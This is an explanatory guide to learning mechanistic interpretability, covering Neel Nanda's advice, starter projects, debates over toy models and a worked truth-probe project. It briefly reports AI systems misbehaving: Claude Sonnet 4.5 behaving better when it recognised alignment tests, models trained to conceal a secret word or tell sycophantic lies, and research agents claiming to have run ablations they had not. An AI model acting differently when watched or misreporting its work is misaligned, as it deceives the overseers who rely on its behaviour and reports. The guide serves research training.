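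The second is finding circuits by patching or deleting heads and layers, as in the John and Mary paper. Nanda still wants beginners to learn these techniques, but he objects that researchers who had found which components mattered often had no good next step, because a single head or layer rarely has one clear meaning. A new circuit is no longer enough for a worthwhile paper unless it reveals something deeper about the model. By that standard, the acronym circuit would be hard to justify as a new project today, although its finding about position is the kind of extra result Nanda asks for.

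Nanda objects to small improvements in the design of sparse autoencoders and to papers whose only motivation is to try them on something new. He still recommends them for exploring a model when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

Nanda placed these warnings after the advice on first projects, and told beginners not to worry about novelty or fads until later, so toy problems are still useful as practice. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks as exercises, normally one a month, and had planned to resume in September 2026 after a summer break. One puzzle is to work out how a model finds the largest number in a list, which is very similar to a grade A problem from 2022.

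### The starter projects of 2025

Nanda's guide replaces the long list with a handful of suggestions. Between the two, in February 2025, he published *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited about*, a list for applicants to his stream of MATS, a research mentoring programme. It opened with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These were new, poorly understood and already available in versions small enough for a beginner to study.

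Some of the 2025 projects replicate and extend a paper. One starts from the finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Repeating this on a new model is fairly easy because the learner can reuse the original data, while looking for a similar direction for a different concept is harder because it requires new data. Another applies the methods of *Thought Anchors*, a paper on reasoning models, to new kinds of prompt. A third tests whether probes for true and false statements still work on a newer model.

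The rest are more open-ended:

- use Neuronpedia's attribution graphs, which map how interpretable components contribute to an output, to form a hypothesis about a small model, and then test it by other means
- find the secret word that researchers have trained a model to conceal, using as many methods as possible
- explore models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code
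- investigate prompts on which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer

Nanda advises doing some projects of each type, since beginners tend to have less experience with open-ended exploration. He advises them against projects that need a lot of computing power or very technical methods.

Replication is still the first suggestion, as it was in 2022. The main change is that most of the new projects use models that can hold a conversation, reason at length or conceal information, whereas a learner who followed the old list would usually have studied GPT-2 or something smaller.

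### The argument over toy problems

Some researchers had doubted the value of the older problems well before Nanda did. Stephen Casper criticised the field's reliance on toy problems in 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked the main safety argument for the research, that it could reveal whether a model was deceiving people. Nanda had suggested that even identifying circuits in random parts of a model might help. Segerie couldn't see how, and gave the John and Mary circuit as an example of a result that has no bearing on deception. Both critics also worried about how many newcomers the field was attracting.

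In a later debate, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Segerie considered a stronger version of the argument, in which researchers would catalogue every type of feature in a model. He thought the idea was poorly specified and said similar attempts on image models hadn't really worked, though early results with sparse autoencoders had changed his mind a little.

This is a much stronger objection to a research programme than to a training exercise. Nanda told beginners in 2022 that the goal of a first problem was to learn and have fun, and someone who spends two weeks on a sorting model has lost very little even if the result is useless. More is lost if hundreds of people learn on such problems and then make careers of them.

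By the end of 2025 Nanda had accepted much of the criticism. Wiblin's summary of their July interview describes a more modest hope, that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the DeepMind team's new approach and named Casper among those who had reached similar conclusions earlier.

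The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test of whether the work is making progress towards a goal that matters. They drew this lesson partly from their 2024 research on sparse autoencoders. They measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

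Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers used a steering vector to suppress that awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

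Nanda and colleagues exclude toy models and GPT-2 Small from the settings they consider generally useful, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that don't exist in advanced models. They accept that projects on small models can be good, but ask for a more convincing justification. They often recommend that less experienced researchers compromise by starting with a realistic model and a provisional proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then changing the task if necessary.

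Critics of this approach think it will filter out the most important discoveries. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think most researchers already prefer such work, so the field needs more people doing directed research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that interpretability methods take extra effort, and that if researchers judge them only against simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

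Others still defend full reverse engineering. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a reply by Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing at a fault from printed messages. A fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change.

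Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. The John and Mary circuit contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, while his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head has 64 channels). Their test is also stricter than the one in the acronym paper, because they average the unused components over general text instead of over task prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models designed to be interpretable, while the older paper explained an existing model.

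The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, joined the debate in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and that the field is not close to being able to do this for the AlgZoo models. ARC and Nanda are using different standards, which explains the apparent conflict with his view that toy models have taught the field what they can. Nanda wanted to know whether such models contain any algorithm a person can understand, and they sometimes do. ARC wants a complete explanation, and by that standard a model with about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-2's parameters can still be too hard to explain.

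## Running short projects and moving on to original research

A beginner who has picked a problem still has to decide how to start, usually without a hypothesis to test. Nanda treats this as normal in his April 2025 posts on the research process. He divides a project into four phases, each with its own aim.

### The four phases

Ideation means choosing a problem. During exploration, the researcher doesn't yet know the right questions, so they gather information by plotting activations, varying prompts, reading outputs and following up anything that looks odd. The understanding stage begins when the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test. Distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims, gathering enough evidence to convince a sceptic, and writing up the results.

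In one of Nanda's examples, a researcher starts with a vague question about what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Exploration might lead to a testable hypothesis, for example that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the special token marking the end of the message.

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding phase when they are still exploring. They expect a clear next step and feel bad when they don't have one. In his experience, working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. Researchers also move back and forth between phases, since a strange result can require more exploration and a first draft often reveals a missing experiment.

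### Fast skills first

Nanda sorts research skills by how long people wait to find out whether they did something well.

| Feedback arrives in | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up; recognising a bad idea in advance |
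| Months | Having good research ideas |

A learner can debug a dozen experiments in a day but may need months to discover that a project idea was poor. Nanda therefore tells beginners to first practise the skills they can learn quickly, and to get their project ideas from a mentor or by extending a paper. Even among the quicker skills, learning to notice that a result only looks like evidence for a claim can take much longer than learning to run the experiment.

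Nanda calls the skills that take longest to learn "research taste", meaning the intuitions that guide a researcher when there is no obvious right answer. Taste includes choosing problems, telling interesting anomalies from dull ones, and designing experiments that will settle a question. He thinks beginners can mostly ignore it until they have learned the basics.

Others put more weight on research taste. Carlini's *How to win a best paper award* calls good taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research. This is compatible with Nanda's advice, because the most important skill can still be a bad one to practise first. But the mentoring programme MATS now assesses applicants to its empirical track on research taste as well as technical skill, so anyone planning to apply can't ignore taste for long.

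Nanda's exercises for developing research taste all involve making predictions. A learner can read a paper's introduction, guess the methods and results, and then read on. A learner with a mentor can privately rate a list of ideas out of ten, compare scores with the mentor, and ask about the biggest disagreements.

### Mini-projects, then sprints

Nanda recommends following the first month of study with two to four weeks of mini-projects, each lasting one to five days. These are throwaway projects, so the learner doesn't need an original idea or a public write-up.

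During exploration, a learner who goes two hours without learning anything should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, the learner should look for a faster way to get the same information. Someone who feels stuck can set a five-minute timer and list things to try. Each project ends with at least an hour's review of what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

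The learner then gradually moves to sprints of one or two weeks and chooses problems more carefully. At the end of each sprint, the learner drops the project by default and continues only if it is going very well. This limits a poor project to two weeks but lets a good one grow into months of work. The limits on time spent without learning anything also loosen a little. Five hours is now a reason to change approach, and two days is a reason to consider changing project.

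These numbers are rules of thumb. They help people who tend to spend weeks on a doomed idea, but people who already give up at the first difficulty may need the opposite advice. Nanda warns that those who switch too often never learn how to get unstuck.

### A worked example: probing for truth

One of Nanda's starter projects is to repeat a 2023 paper's truth probes on a newer model and try to find cases where they fail. The five-day schedule below is hypothetical, but published results show roughly what a learner would find.

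Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a language model's activations contain a direction for truth. They used templates to write simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with one true and one false version for each city. They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't score well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

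Using activation patching on Llama 2 models, they found that information about the whole statement tends to collect at its last word and full stop. They trained probes on the residual stream there, using 80% of a dataset for training and testing on the other 20% or on a different dataset. Their simplest probe is a difference of means:

`θ = mean(true) − mean(false),  p(true) = σ(θ · x)`

Here x is an activation minus the dataset's average, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In the larger models, this probe was about as accurate as logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, but its direction worked much better for steering. They scored steering from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on the city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77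 and logistic regression 0.13.

On day one, the learner chooses the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, but gets the code working on a smaller model first. The learner then runs Llama once over about 1,600 statements about cities and saves the activation at the full stop in every layer, which produces roughly 420 megabytes of data. Each probe then trains in seconds. The learner also reads 20 random statements, checks that the model knows the answers, and writes down a prediction.

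On day two, the learner trains a probe at every layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this on the same model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and found almost perfect scores from layer 4 onwards. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A learner who skipped the negated statements might wrongly conclude that the early probes detect truth.

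One possible explanation for the reversal is that the early layers represent only whether the city and country go together, as they do even in the false statement "Paris is not in France." Marks and Tegmark suggested this after seeing a similar reversal in Llama 2. If it is right, training on statements together with their negations should help, because the association would no longer predict whether a statement is true. The learner tests this on day three. This training did help in the original paper, mainly with other negated statements.

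The rest of day three is for new topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons between numbers, and in the two larger models the probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Counting is harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contain the information, but the first probe's direction misses most of it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the longer sentences also play a part.

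Day four is for baselines, starting with asking the model whether each statement is true. Marks and Tegmark found that this worked surprisingly poorly, even with worked examples in the prompt, but a newer chat model may do better. If asking the model is as accurate as the probe, the probe has no practical advantage on these statements.

The learner should also check the probability the model assigns to each sentence. In the largest Llama 2 model, probability and truth had a correlation of 0.85 on the city statements, so a probe that detects likely text could be mistaken for a truth probe. The correlation was −0.63 on the negated statements, which makes them a good test of whether the probe detects truth or likely text.

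Another control is to shuffle the training labels. With about 1,300 training statements and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so only its score on new statements is informative. With shuffled labels, that score should fall to about 0.5.

On the last day, the learner reads a random sample of the probe's errors and tries once more to break it, perhaps by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement. When Poulis and colleagues added this question, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the original ones. The learner then does the hour's review and decides whether to go on.

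Repeating these tests on another model would be good practice but a weak paper, so the default is to stop. A learner interested in lies might continue. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of example, including these lies, did well, but this doesn't show that it would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data. A learner could test that in a two-week sprint.

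### How projects go wrong

In *My research process*, Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. He expects that at least one paper he co-wrote in the past year or two is substantially false.

The most tempting mistake is to believe an exciting result too soon. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten exciting hunches is true, and that a quick experiment supports 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 hunches, the experiment supports 9 true ones and 18 false ones, so a supported hunch has only a one-in-three chance of being true. This example illustrates why Nanda treats excitement as a warning sign. He recommends listing the ways the claim could be false before testing it, then running the experiment most likely to refute it.

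Researchers can hand-pick examples without noticing, because they tend to remember the prompts that worked. A write-up that contains only striking cases is a bad sign. Nanda wants researchers to study randomly chosen examples, publish some of them, and record which predictions they made before seeing the results. A single hand-picked example is enough only to show that at least one such case exists.

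Weak baselines make a method look better than it is. Nanda's example is RMU, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it depended on a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model. Researchers should compare their method with what people would otherwise use, which for steering is often a change to the prompt. They should put as much effort into tuning that alternative as they put into their own method.

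Nanda often dismisses papers because he can think of a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. Research on truth probes provides a mild example. One team reported that truth occupies two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses under negation, but they had only looked at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues later found that the two directions were about equally important at that layer, but that the reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and faded in later ones. The original result depended partly on the choice of layer, which the team would have discovered by running the same analysis at every layer.

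The last common failure is to chase one anomaly for days. Marks and Tegmark found an anomaly that a beginner might spend a week on. A direction they derived from probable and improbable text, with no true or false labels, steered the 13-billion-parameter model almost as well as some truth directions did, though its probe classified truth poorly. They listed this as an open question and moved on. Nanda recommends that researchers set a timer for every hour or two to remind themselves to ask whether they are still learning anything.

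### Writing up and finding a mentor

Nanda advises people to start writing up their results once they reach the sprint stage. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he recommends building a paper around one to three specific new claims, the evidence for them, and a reason for the reader to care. He writes a short summary first, then an outline, then the full text. He considers blog posts fine for a first attempt and thinks well of carefully analysed negative results.

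Public work also helps in finding a mentor. Nanda suggests writing to a paper's first author instead of its most famous one, who is probably too busy. A request to talk about the paper, ideally sent with a small piece of work that builds on it, is much easier to accept than a request for supervision.

### When to use AI tools

Nanda's 2025 warning against AI-generated code applied only to learning, such as doing exercises or getting to know a new library. For research, he thought it was a mistake not to rely heavily on AI for coding. He preferred Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant, to Claude Code, a more independent agent, because Cursor made it easier to read the AI's code. If an AI had written most of the code, he advised rewriting key experiments by hand before publication.

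Agents have since taken over much more of the work. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who calls Claude Code almost a "magic box" that returns a first answer to a question with hardly any human effort. Papailiopoulos used to write something clumsy or ask a student to try the idea. Poulis and colleagues also credit Claude Code with helping to develop their experiments.

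In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan says that checking results is now the bottleneck. He describes AI agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. His system for evaluating their research checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. But the system also relies on AI agents, which researchers don't yet have good ways to evaluate.

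This weakens one part of Nanda's plan. He put writing and debugging code first because feedback is fast, but agents have reduced the effort these tasks take more than they have for other research skills. The main reason to practise them now is that someone who has never built a probe will struggle to notice when an agent has tested one on the data used to train it. In the truth project, a sensible compromise would be to write the first probe by hand and let an agent run the same test on other layers and datasets.

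MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants from using language models for any written part of their application unless a particular test or form allows it.

### Does the advice work?

Nanda's main evidence is his own experience. He had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025, and reports that people completely new to the field often publish at a top conference after a few months in his MATS stream. One graduate, Paul Bogdan, led the work on reasoning models that Nanda now suggests beginners extend. Joseph Bloom, whom he also mentored there, heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS.

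Nanda's MATS stream follows a similar pattern to his guide. For the round described in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and submitted a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. About 32 people then entered a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week sprint in pairs. The roughly eight people with the best projects went on to 12 weeks of in-person research. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gives the same length and number of participants for the next round's online phase.

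The successes are hard to credit to the method because the participants are so heavily selected. About 2,200 people applied to MATS as a whole for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, and a cohort has about 120 places, or one for every 18 applicants. Nanda's stream then selects again for the skill it teaches. People who can produce good research in 12 hours might have done well under many kinds of training.

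They also get help that a reader of the guide doesn't. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week in the final phase. When he started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He also noticed a marked improvement in his scholars over six months, but attributed much of it to better language models. MATS reports that participants rated a recent programme 9.4 out of 10 and that about 75% continue into an extension. Those figures suggest a good programme, but they are weak evidence of whether short projects teach research better than something else would.

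There is a reasonable case for studying longer first. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming or running a start-up because the feedback is worse. A faulty program can crash, whereas a flawed experiment can still produce a beautiful graph. Beginners who know little statistics or machine learning may therefore repeat the same mistake across many mini-projects without noticing. A longer course, or a PhD with a good supervisor, gives more chances for somebody to point it out.

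Nanda thinks supervision matters more than the length of study. He has no PhD and thinks the years it takes are often better spent elsewhere, but accepts that a PhD suits some people, especially those who want to pursue a subject no company would fund. He recommends that people who are unsure about committing to the field try a small project over a weekend, which he expects to teach them more about whether the work suits them than reading papers would.
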